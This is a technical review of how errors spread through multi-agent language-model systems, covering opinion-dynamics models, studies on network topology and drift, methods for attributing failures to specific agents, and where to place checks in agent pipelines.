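In all these systems, a person decided who reads whom. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) let the agents decide. The networks grew over 100 steps. In each step, agents sent persuasive messages to possible partners, and the receivers chose how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning to give each sender. Agent types that were already prominent got more opportunities to connect, so some concentration was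 built in, but the agents' choices determined which type benefited.

The stronger model usually became more influential, measured by how much agents of its type sent compared with how much they received. But an agent's role could matter more than its ability. Agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash and the explainers on a weaker Gemini model. Letting agents choose whom to consult may therefore move the checkers to the edge of the network.

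The researchers then froze the networks and ran them for five rounds on 50 questions. They report that false claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. True evidence from central agents also spread further. They give no figures for this comparison, and the accompanying chart, according to its caption, instead compares networks whose prominent agents are reliable with networks whose prominent agents are unreliable. Correct answers became more common over the rounds in the reliable networks, and false claims became more common in the unreliable ones.

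A central position seems to amplify whatever the agent there passes on, so weakening central agents regardless of their reliability can do harm. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced the weight of messages from the dominant type of agent to the other type, truthfulness rose modestly if the dominant type was less reliable and fell if it was more reliable.

The scaling study's experiments with mixed teams don't support putting the best model in the centre. In all three model families, teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points lower on web research than teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers. With about 100 tasks, differences of that size could be chance, but they make sense because the workers find the facts, and a strong orchestrator can't pass on facts that its workers missed.

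### The averaging model

Mathematical work on how opinions spread through a group usually starts from a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent i has a credence x_i, its probability that some claim is true. In every round, it moves part of the way towards the average credence of the agents it reads:

x_i(t+1) = (1 − ε) × x_i(t) + ε × (its neighbours' average credence in round t).

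With ε at ½, it moves halfway. Suppose one of five agents is certain that heat pump sales more than doubled, and the other four are certain that sales did not. The model predicts that the group will eventually agree, and the network determines what they agree on.

| Network | Position of the mistaken agent | Final credence of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | anywhere | 20% |
| Star | a leaf | 12.5% |
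| Star | the hub | 50% |
| One-way chain | first | 100% |
| One-way chain | any later position | 0% |

In the star, all four leaves read only the hub, so the hub has as much weight in the outcome as the four leaves combined. In the chain, the first agent reads no other agent and never changes its view, and every later agent gradually adopts that view. If language-model agents behaved like this, a diagram of the network would be enough to choose which agent to check.

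The Friedkin–Johnsen model, a variant from sociology, adds a pull back to each agent's own first opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ × (the result of the averaging step) + (1 − λ) × x_i(0).

When λ is ½ and the mistaken agent is the hub of the star, the agents no longer reach agreement. The hub settles at 75%. The leaves settle at 25%, half of what they reached under plain averaging. An agent that starts with a correct view and keeps giving it some weight therefore limits the damage from a mistaken neighbour.

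In both models, every agent's credence must stay within the group's starting range. If the five agents start between 20% and 60%, none can ever reach 61%. Researchers can therefore test whether real agents average their credences by checking whether any of them leave the starting range.

### Evidence that topology matters little

Dhayalkar (2026) ran such a test in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, using eight small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The claims were 15 true statements, 15 common myths and 15 questions without a settled answer.

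In the basic measurement, the model sees a conversation in which it has already given a credence, for example 20%, for a claim such as "Bats are blind". It then receives another participant's estimate and gives a new credence. Dhayalkar calculated the credence from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible two-digit answer, which avoids the randomness of generated text. Dhayalkar made 73,080 such measurements across the eight models.

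If models simply averaged their credence with a peer's, every new credence would fall between the old one and the peer's. Depending on the model, 22 to 68% fell outside that range. Some of this has nothing to do with the peer, since models also change their credence when merely asked to reconsider. But 4 to 38% fell outside the range in the direction opposite to this drift. When the two credences differed by at least 30 percentage points, the model moved away from its peer in 5 to 24% of cases, which no choice of averaging weights can reproduce.

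Dhayalkar next placed 12 copies of a model in a network for eight rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour per round. The networks were a mesh, a ring, a star and a "small world", which has mostly local links and a few long ones. Final credence in false claims differed by at most 11 percentage points between networks for the same model, but by up to 82 between models. For example, groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended at 14% and groups of Gemma-3-4B at 79%.

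In the third stage, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into an update rule and applied it to 10,000 simulated agents for 30 rounds, in 27 random networks with different densities. After accounting for other factors, the network's connectivity explained none of the remaining variation in the final average credence.

The proposed cause is drift. If each round shifts the group's average by a small amount b, then after t rounds the average has moved by t × b, wherever it started. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an exchange between two agents raised their average credence in a myth by 9.6 percentage points. At that rate, a group that starts at 30% would reach certainty in eight rounds. The model drifted almost as much on true statements, by 10.0 points, so it was agreeing with claims whether or not they were true.

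The wording of messages also mattered more than the structure of the network. With the same network and starting credences, simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average credence of 30% when they stated their estimates with certainty and 61% when they hedged. Certainty lowered the final credence in seven of the eight models compared with neutral wording. Xie and colleagues found the opposite, that more persuasive messages corrupted more runs, but their messages gave agents reasons to act on a claim, while Dhayalkar's contained only a number.

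### How far that evidence reaches

The simulation's finding that connectivity doesn't predict the final credence is weak evidence against the averaging model, which can predict the same thing. In that model, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees, but where links are symmetric and agents have equal weight, the final credence depends only on the average starting credence. The better evidence against averaging is that final credences often depended little on starting ones. For the two smallest Qwen models and Llama, a group that started at 30% ended at about the same credence as one that started at 70%.

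Drift also doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B had slightly negative average drift on the myths, yet most of their simulated groups came to believe the false claims. One possible reason is that the drift figures cover 15 myths, while the group runs used only two: that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains.

Dhayalkar also tested committed agents, which in the simulation returned to a credence of 95% after every round, so they backed every claim, including the two myths. Raising their share to 10% moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points, whereas in models of human opinion such a minority can win over everyone else. The increase mainly prevented consensus. The share of Llama groups that reached it fell from 100% to zero, and that of Mistral groups from 91% to 10%.

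Part of this fragmentation may be an artifact of how agreement was measured. Dhayalkar counted a group as agreeing if the standard deviation of its credences was below 0.12. If the committed 10% of agents stay at 95% and all the others agree on exactly 50%, the standard deviation is 0.135. Such a group would count as divided if the calculation includes the committed agents. That would fit the much smaller drop in consensus for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, whose groups generally ended nearer to 95%. The small shift in the average does not depend on this threshold, so the finding that committed agents failed to capture the group still holds for these simulations.

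### A hidden anchor

If agents don't average, something other than their neighbours must be moving them. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, propose that each agent has an internal belief, its anchor, which never appears in the conversation but keeps pulling on its answers:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α × (sum of its neighbours' differences from x_i) + β_i × (b_i − x_i(t)).

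Here α is the strength of the neighbours' influence, b_i is the anchor and β_i is the anchor's strength. This is the averaging model when β_i is zero and the Friedkin–Johnsen model when b_i is the agent's first answer. Unlike in Friedkin–Johnsen, the anchor can be an answer the agent has never given, so the group can move outside the range of its first answers.

Pokharel and Dantu had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. The copies were arranged in a one-way ring, and in each of five rounds, each copy read one neighbour's answer and revised its own. The experiment used three open models on ten cases, with three runs of each case per model, for a total of 90 runs. The probability given to the correct disease often rose above any agent's starting probability, which could not happen if the agents were only averaging their probabilities.

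An anchor adds adjustable numbers to the model, so the model will fit past data better whether or not the anchor is real. The team therefore estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the third run.

| Model | Variation in the third run explained by averaging | By the anchor model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13% | worse than predicting the average change |

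Only Llama's results clearly support the idea. Its anchors also pulled agents towards the correct diagnosis on these cases. On a question about a popular myth, the same mechanism could pull a whole group towards the wrong answer, much as Dhayalkar observed. The experiment shows how agents could reach answers that couldn't be predicted from their neighbours or their own first answers. Because every run used the same ring, it can't show whether anchors make topology irrelevant.

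### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because agents differ in how much they can know without their neighbours. All 12 agents in one of Dhayalkar's groups are copies of the same model judging a familiar claim, and a message adds only a percentage. No agent has a fact that another lacks, so it matters little who reads whom. In the heat pump system, by contrast, the analyst relies on researcher A for the sales figures, so what it believes depends on the arrow between them.

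The scaling study found a similar pattern. On financial analysis, where agents combine separate findings, teams tended to have a larger advantage over a single agent when their exchange was estimated to reduce uncertainty more (a correlation of 0.71). In Minecraft, where every agent can already see the inventory, the correlation was 0.18 and could have been chance. But a well-placed corrector may lose its advantage once agents have good private evidence (covered under "Hostile and committed agents").

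The studies also measure different outcomes. Dhayalkar measured a group's average belief and reported no comparison between placing a single mistaken agent in the hub and placing it in a leaf. Xie and colleagues made that comparison and counted the agents an error reached. Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks. A network could easily change how far one agent's mistake spreads without changing the average belief about the Great Wall in a group of identical models after eight rounds.

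Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. Without committed agents, simulated groups of Gemma-3-4B reached consensus every time, and in 88% of their runs on the false claims, they agreed that the claim was true. Most theory about topology concerns how quickly a group agrees, but fast agreement doesn't help an operator if the answer is wrong.

The number of rounds and the direction of communication also matter. Drift outweighs the agents' starting beliefs only after repeated rounds, and Dhayalkar's groups ran for eight or thirty. A workflow that runs once gives each agent only one or two chances to drift. None of Dhayalkar's networks was a one-way chain, the structure where an agent's position matters most under the averaging model.

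Model size probably explains less. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended up accepting the false claims while groups of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected them, so there is no simple trend even within one family. We don't know whether the largest current models drift this way, partly because their providers often don't release the token probabilities needed to measure it.

No study described here varies the network and the agents' private evidence together, which would be the direct test. Operators can partly test this on their own systems. Dhayalkar suggests measuring a model's drift on known falsehoods in pairs before using it in a group. Operators can also measure the effect of position by planting the same harmless error in the hub and then in a leaf, and counting the wrong final results. If drift is the larger problem, changing the model or the wording of messages is likely to help more than rearranging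 the network or moving a check to another agent.

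## Finding the agent where an error begins

In the heat pump report, the most visible mistake is the advice to double factory capacity. The analyst who wrote it calculated correctly, but from a false figure that researcher A had produced by swapping digits. An operator would probably check the analyst first, but new instructions for the analyst would not stop researcher A from making the same mistake again. To fix the right agent, the operator has to separate the error an agent received from the error it added.

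### Measuring what each agent adds

Yu and colleagues built a method for this, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It starts from pairs of runs in which the same agents answer the same question with the same settings, but the researchers insert an error into one run of each pair. The other run doesn't have to be correct, because the method measures only what the inserted error changes.

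A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent. It gives the difference between the agent's inputs four scores from 0 to 1, one each for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. It scores the difference between the outputs the same way.

From many such pairs, REPA fits two matrices for each agent v:

change in input = A_v × (changes in outside material and in upstream agents' outputs)

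change in output = M_v × (change in input)

The input matrix A_v describes how much of an upstream change ends up in the agent's input. The response matrix M_v describes how the agent's output changes as a result, including shifts between categories, such as a false fact in the input leading to invented content in the output. The fit minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries, and no entry can be negative.

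The team settled on about 100 measurements per agent. Going from 5 to 100 narrowed the range of uncertainty to about a fifth of its width, which is roughly what we'd expect because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Halving the range from there would take about 400 measurements per agent.

REPA predicts the effect of a new error using only the measured change at the point where the error enters. It calculates how the first agent's output will change, uses that prediction to calculate the changes for the agents that read the output, and continues in order until the final answer. The calculation multiplies the matrices along each path and adds the contributions where paths meet.

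Unlike the contagion model, this calculation doesn't assume that the paths are independent. But it is a sum in which each input's contribution doesn't depend on what the other inputs contain, so it can't represent an agent that rejects a figure because a second source contradicts it.

Suppose a researcher, an analyst and a writer work in a chain, with each agent's output becoming the next agent's input. The researcher's response is 0.5, the analyst's is 1.2 and the writer's is 0.8, each a single number instead of a matrix. An error that changes the researcher's input by 1 changes its output by 0.5, the analyst's output by 0.6 and the writer's output by 0.48 (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8). Only the analyst amplifies the error, because only its response is above 1. For example, one wrong total might lead it to both a wrong growth rate and a wrong recommendation.

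Halving any of the three responses would halve the final change to 0.24, so the best agent to change is the one whose response is easiest to lower, which may not be the amplifier.

REPA uses a second calculation to find a faulty agent. The observer scores how much worse each agent did its job than in the reference run, and REPA subtracts the part of this decline that upstream agents explain:

own decline of v = max(0, decline of v − Σ_u w_vu × decline of u), summed over the agents u that v reads.

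The weights w come from a separate fit. The agent with the largest own decline is the first candidate for repair. For example, suppose the observer measures declines of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 in the chain and, for simplicity, the weights equal the responses, 1.2 and 0.8.

| Agent | Measured decline | Inherited | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Analyst | 0.60 | 1.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 | 0 |
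| Writer | 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 | 0.02 |

The analyst's work declined most, but the researcher's decline explains all of it. The score counts the analyst's usual amplification as inherited, so finding amplifiers requires looking at the response matrices. The score subtracts nothing for an agent that reads no other agent's work, so it would still identify the researcher as the source if the false figure had come from the client's brief.

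### How well the estimates hold up

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions they had not used for fitting. They ranked combinations of workflow, error type and entry point by how strongly the final answer changed, and compared this ranking with the predicted one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 for REPA across the three Qwen models. It averaged 0.47 for direct regression, which fits one matrix from the entry point to the final answer and ignores the agents in between.

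REPA had a much smaller advantage in predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. It is therefore better suited to ranking risks than to estimating them. The reliability of the ranking also varied by subject, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 across ten sets of questions.

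REPA's advantage over direct regression in ranking may come partly from extra information. REPA takes account of where the error entered, whereas direct regression used the same matrix for every entry point in a workflow. The observer also received a description of the inserted error, which could have influenced its scores even though it was told not to treat the description as evidence. The team later checked the observer's reliability, but they used a different scoring procedure and compared the observer with other language models (GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8) rather than with people.

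To test REPA, the researchers disabled one agent by telling it to return only a notice that no answer was available. REPA found that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that used the same changes without subtracting the inherited part. The false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. However, the researchers always disabled the first agent, so a rule that always blamed that agent would probably have done well too. A missing answer is also easier to notice than two swapped digits.

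The repair experiment put more varied faults in one or two agents at a time, which lowered accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring the original instructions of one agent chosen by REPA raised it to 31%. Restoring a random agent, the final agent or the agent with the largest change worked less well. However, the researchers had a healthy run for comparison and knew which instructions to restore, while an operator whose original instructions are faulty has neither.

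REPA can also choose which agent should receive retrieved evidence. Giving the evidence to that one agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. There was no comparison with giving it to a different single agent, so much of the gain may have come from the evidence itself rather than the choice of agent.

A method that looks for one faulty agent is less useful when all agents receive the same false input. These shared errors reduced the workflows' accuracy far more than an error given to one agent, though the size of the drop depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop. After a failure of this kind, an operator should check the shared input before checking any agent.

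All these results come from Qwen models and deliberate faults, most of them small edits that a language model wrote. Agents may respond differently to mistakes that arise naturally.

### Working from the log of a failed run

When a production system fails, its operators usually have only the log and rarely have a successful run to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues created the standard test for diagnosing failures from logs, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 failed runs of teams assembled by an algorithm. People labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

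The team tested three ways of using a language model as an evaluator to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contains the mistake. The method that best identified the agent responsible was different from the one that best identified the step.

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, replaced the single evaluator with a panel, called ECHO. Three evaluators judged the log of each run independently, each with different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to look for patterns. Their votes counted in proportion to their stated confidence. The table compares the methods when the evaluator doesn't know the correct answer to the task, as is usual in production.

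| Method | Right agent, hand-designed | Right agent, assembled | Exact step, hand-designed | Exact step, assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 29% | 4% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 53% | 53% | 2% | 15% |
| One step at a time | 34% | 28% | 7% | 18% |
| Repeated halving | 36% | 30% | 7% | 17% |
| ECHO panel | 68% | 67% | 27% | 27% |

The panel's 27% accuracy in finding the exact step is much better than chance on the long hand-designed runs, but not much better than chance on the assembled ones, which have about ten steps. Near misses are also of limited use. With the correct answer available, the panel came within five steps of the labeled step in 61% of hand-designed runs, but that window can cover 11 steps, about a third of a typical run.

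Small misjudgements add up quickly when an evaluator looks for an error by repeatedly halving the run. A run of 32 steps takes five decisions, so an evaluator that chose the correct half 80% of the time would find the exact step in only 33% of runs. The observed 7% implies that each choice was correct about 59% of the time, not much better than guessing.

Finding the agent is easier than finding the step, partly because one agent may speak many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an evaluator can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Later methods model how errors move between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that scores how abnormal each step looks and how much that score rises from the previous step, much as REPA subtracts inherited decline.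 *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy in its own comparison on both parts of Who&When, but every method tested was still much less accurate at finding the step than the agent.

### Problems with the labels

Some of the remaining error may lie in the labels. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, looking for the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the fault they identified was at the labelled decisive step in 40 runs, before it in 37 and after it in 11. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. When the fault came before the labelled step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step merely acted on it.

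The human labels may still be right despite this difference. An agent might correct a false assumption before acting on it, so the first false statement may not be the first step whose correction would save the run. The earlier origins also come from a language model's reading of the logs, and no person systematically checked that reading.

A stronger criticism concerns runs that ended because of a software fault. In 26 of the 58 hand-designed runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute the error to the orchestrator in 4 of these 25 runs and to another agent in the other 21. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a text search of the raw logs, so this result doesn't depend on their annotator. An evaluator can therefore score well on these runs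 by blaming a web-browsing agent for an answer that came from the software.

Human labels are less consistent on long runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each failure. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for runs of about 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs of about 120 steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the steps labelled as mistakes in failed runs had caused the failures. The researchers restarted agents from different points in a failed run and estimated the chance of success from each. If a labelled mistake caused the failure, that chance should fall at the labelled step. For 66% of the labels, it didn't. Language models used as judges also agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. One of the two newest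 judges reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, and the other reported mistakes in all ten. Those mistakes may have been real, but the runs still succeeded, so an operator who redid every run with a reported mistake would redo many good ones.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a finished log can't show whether an event caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives the labels a much firmer basis, although inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

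Rerunning a corrected step can mislead too, because language models don't always give the same answer. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which running failed tasks again, with no guidance, repaired 6.9% of them. An operator should therefore compare a proposed fix with several reruns without the fix. Even a fix that works may act on a later step and leave the original fault in place.

### Asking the agents themselves

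*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested whether the agents in a failed run could identify which component was at fault. Each agent first reviews its own behaviour and notes any suspicions about the others. It then votes privately on which components were at fault, and the component with the most votes is blamed. The paper also tested versions in which agents read one another's reviews before voting, and versions in which they also questioned one another.

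They used 121 assembled-team runs from Who&When, a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a financial trading system with twelve agents. In the clinic and the trading system, they inserted the faults themselves. For comparison, a single evaluator based on the same language model read the whole log. The results for the trading system were:

| Model | Single evaluator | Private vote after own review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after reading and questioning |
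|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 85% | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40% | 67% | 54% | 50% |

Sharing the reviews made the agents converge on the wrong culprit. The trading data included financial results dated after the simulated day, which was harmless, but many reviews mentioned it. After reading the reviews, agents often still voted for the true culprit but also voted for the fundamentals analyst, which had used that data. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Questioning undid much of this false consensus, but the agents also adopted one another's other suspicions.

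The single evaluator often missed errors that began early. In the clinic, a doctor agent makes the first assessment. The doctor was at fault in 180 trials, sometimes together with another component, and the single evaluator identified the exact fault in 3 of them. It usually blamed a later component or reported no fault. The agents' vote with questioning was right in 45 of these trials, although this version did worse in the clinic than private voting.

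Private voting did better than the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and system, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. On the Who&When runs, private voting found the responsible agent 48 to 55% of the time, and the single evaluator 31 to 41%. ECHO scored higher on similar runs, at 67%, but Banerjee and colleagues tested it with a different model.

The comparison doesn't show that agents have special insight into their own work. Private voting combined several judgements, and in the clinic and the trading system it used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single evaluator, which made one call. A panel of outside evaluators with the same token budget might do as well. The protocol also received the true number of faulty components, whereas the evaluator could name any number, including none. Because the agents share a model, they may also miss the same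 errors (see "Errors that agents and checkers share").

### Choosing the next audit

Operators can use these estimates to rank agents by the damage they are likely to cause, multiplying how often each agent starts an error by how much of that error reaches the final answer. In the chain above, a change of 1 in the researcher's output becomes 0.96 at the end (1.2 × 0.8). The same change becomes 0.8 if it starts with the analyst and stays at 1 if it starts with the writer. If the researcher, analyst and writer start such errors in 10%, 2% and 4% of runs, the expected changes per run are 0.096, 0.016 and 0.04. The researcher therefore ranks first. The analyst ranks last, even though it amplifies the errors it receives, because it rarely starts one.

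After a failure, the operator can start with the agent identified in the diagnosis and check its input against independent evidence. If the input was already wrong, the operator can next check the agent or document it came from. The search ends at an agent that turned a correct input into a wrong output, or at a source outside the system.

This check often saves more time than it takes. For example, suppose that acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour of reruns and review. If the diagnosis names the right agent 68% of the time, acting on it immediately wastes about 19 minutes on average, so a ten-minute check that reliably exposes wrong diagnoses saves time overall. If the diagnosis names the exact step and is right only 27% of the time, acting on it immediately wastes about 44 minutes on average.

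Correcting the agent where an error began may not be enough to prevent the failure. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Many repairs also left the underlying problem in place. When an agent noticed that it was repeating itself, it typically changed its next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop. Their annotator estimated that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

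Biased diagnoses can also misdirect later audits. In the trading system, the single evaluator based on GPT-OSS 120B attributed the error to the fundamentals analyst in 68 of the 85 runs where another component was at fault. An operator who audited only the agents the evaluator named would keep checking that analyst and learn little about the rest. Also auditing randomly chosen agents, including in runs that appear to have succeeded, would give an estimate of each agent's error rate that doesn't depend on the evaluator.

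## Where to check a pipeline

An operator who has estimated how often each agent errs still has to decide when in a run to check. In a pipeline, each agent works from the output of the one before it. An early check finds an error like researcher A's while it is still easy to see and correct, but it misses any mistakes that later agents make. A check at the end can catch mistakes from every stage, but by then the early ones are harder to spot and more work depends on them.

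### Inspection on a production line

Factories also have to decide where to inspect their work. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) surveys 89 papers on this problem and describes two extreme strategies. A factory can inspect after every stage, which finds defects quickly but may cost more than it saves. Or it can inspect only finished products, which is cheaper but may mean repeating every stage to fix a defect from the first. Defects can also become harder to find as production continues. *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) gives the example of an assembly that is simple to test until the factory adds the outer casing, and impossible to test afterwards.

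Early work on the problem asked both where to inspect and what share of the items to inspect there. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that a factory minimizes the total cost of inspection and scrap by inspecting either every item or none at each point. Intuitively, if every inspection costs the same and every escaped defect does the same harm, doubling the share inspected doubles both the cost and the savings, so if inspecting one item is worthwhile, inspecting the rest is too.

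For a pipeline of agents, this would mean checking a given handoff in every run or in none. The result does not hold if checks compete for a reviewer's limited time (see "Deciding what people should review"). It also leaves out what an operator learns about error rates from auditing a random sample of runs.

### One check among four stages

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, and each adds an error in 10% of runs. A check catches 80% of the errors from the stage just before it. Each further stage an error passes through multiplies that rate by 0.6, so the check catches 48% of errors after one further stage and 29% after two. Removing an error is worth 10.

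A check after stage 2 then removes 0.080 errors per run from stage 2 and 0.048 from stage 1, for a total value of 1.28. The table gives the value of a single check in each position, first with no deduction for repairs and then with 6 deducted for each stage after the faulty one that has to be redone. Correcting the faulty stage carries no deduction.

| Position of the check | Value with free repair | Value when each redone stage costs 6 |
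|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After stage 2 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| After stage 3 | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| After stage 4 | 1.74 | 0.80 |

If repair is free, the best place to check is the end of the pipeline, even though old errors are much harder to find there. A later check misses more of the early errors but also catches new errors from the stages in between, and in this example it always catches more errors overall.

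When repair costs are included, the best position for the check moves to after stage 2. An error from stage 1 that is found after stage 4 costs 18 to repair, which is 8 more than removing it is worth. A check after stage 3 or 4 is therefore worth less than one after stage 2 only if the operator has to repair every error found. An operator who could leave the most expensive errors unrepaired would get 0.99 from a check after stage 2, 3 or 4.

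The result also depends on all stages being equally error-prone. If stage 1 errs in 10% of runs and the others in 2%, the best place for a check is after stage 1, even with free repair. A check there is worth 0.80, compared with 0.64 after stage 2 and less after later stages. Checking after stage 2 would be better than checking after stage 1 only if stage 2 erred in more than 4% of runs.

### Choosing several checks at once

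A 20-stage pipeline has more than a million possible plans for placing checks, because each stage either has a check after it or doesn't. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by building the best long plan from the best shorter ones. As Trippi explains, Pruzan and Jackson applied this method to inspection in 1967. In their model, each inspector looks only for defects that have arisen since the previous inspection, so the value of a check depends only on its own position and that of the check before it.

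Write g(i, j) for the value of a check after stage j when the previous check was after stage i, and c for the cost of a check. The best total value of a plan whose last check is after stage j is

V(j) = the largest value of V(i) + g(i, j) − c over all earlier positions i,

where position 0 stands for the start of the pipeline and V(0) = 0. For 20 stages, this requires only 210 values of g.

In the four-stage example with repair costs, g is 0.80 for a check that covers one stage, 0.99 for two, 0.93 for three and 0.80 for four. The calculation below is for a check that costs 0.70.

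| Last check | Best position of the previous check | V |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | none | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| After stage 2 | none | 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29 |
| After stage 3 | after stage 1 or stage 2 | 0.39 |
| After stage 4 | after stage 2 | 0.29 + 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.58 |

The best plan is to check after stages 2 and 4. Checking after every stage would be better if a check cost less than about 0.61, and no check would be worthwhile if it cost more than 0.99. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* treats the same choice as a search for the shortest route through a network, and includes a version for factories with limited inspection effort.

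Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect. Checks on agents do miss errors, and a later check could catch some of them, so an exact plan would have to track how many old errors remain. Repeated checks may also keep missing the same errors (see "Errors that agents and checkers share"). Rezaei-Malek and colleagues found that dynamic programming was the most common method in their field, used in 29% of the papers, but it becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. Most of the papers also covered a single line of stages, because defects are harder to trace once several lines merge, as the two researchers' findings do in the heat pump system. However, Trippi found that total cost changed little when inspections were somewhat out of place, so rough estimates of the error rates may be good enough.

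For long runs of similar steps, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a simpler rule. They assume that a check always detects an error made since the last check, and that the agent then redoes that whole segment. With n steps, an error rate of ε per step and a check that costs as much as c steps, checking every k steps has an expected cost of

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k.

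The first part is the cost of doing every segment and its check once. Dividing by (1 − ε)^k, the chance that a segment contains no error, accounts for repeating the segments that fail. When errors are rare and checks cost little, the best interval is close to √(c/ε), so a check that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

The team tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where about 5% of steps went wrong. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, required the least total work, as predicted. In a further test, where a check counted as 0.874 steps, checking every four steps left 1 of 100 chains wrong and took the equivalent of about 25 steps in total. Without checks, 49 of 100 chains in a separate set failed.

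These checks were unusually good because software could calculate what each segment should produce, which it can't do for a market report. The rule also assumes that every check takes the same effort, however much work it covers. If the effort grows in proportion to the amount of work inspected, the best choice under the formula is to check after every step, because waiting no longer reduces the total effort spent on checks.

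### Gates in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested early and late checks in a pipeline of four agents, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, that answered 140 questions about company accounts. They altered 346 figures in the researcher's output before the analyst read it, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text.

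They first measured how detectable errors were at each stage. Without seeing any source documents, GPT-4o spotted 72% of the altered figures in the researcher's output, 60% in the analyst's, 53% in the writer's and 51% in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared numbers with the correct ones fell from 92% to 67%. Errors became harder to find, but much more slowly than in the four-stage example. GPT-4o's detection rate ended at 71% of its starting level, whereas multiplying by 0.6 at each stage would have left 22%. Part of the decline may be harmless, since the writer may have left out some altered figures.

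The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements. The gates were programs that checked figures against reference values and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No checks | One check at the end | Gate at each of three handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
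| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

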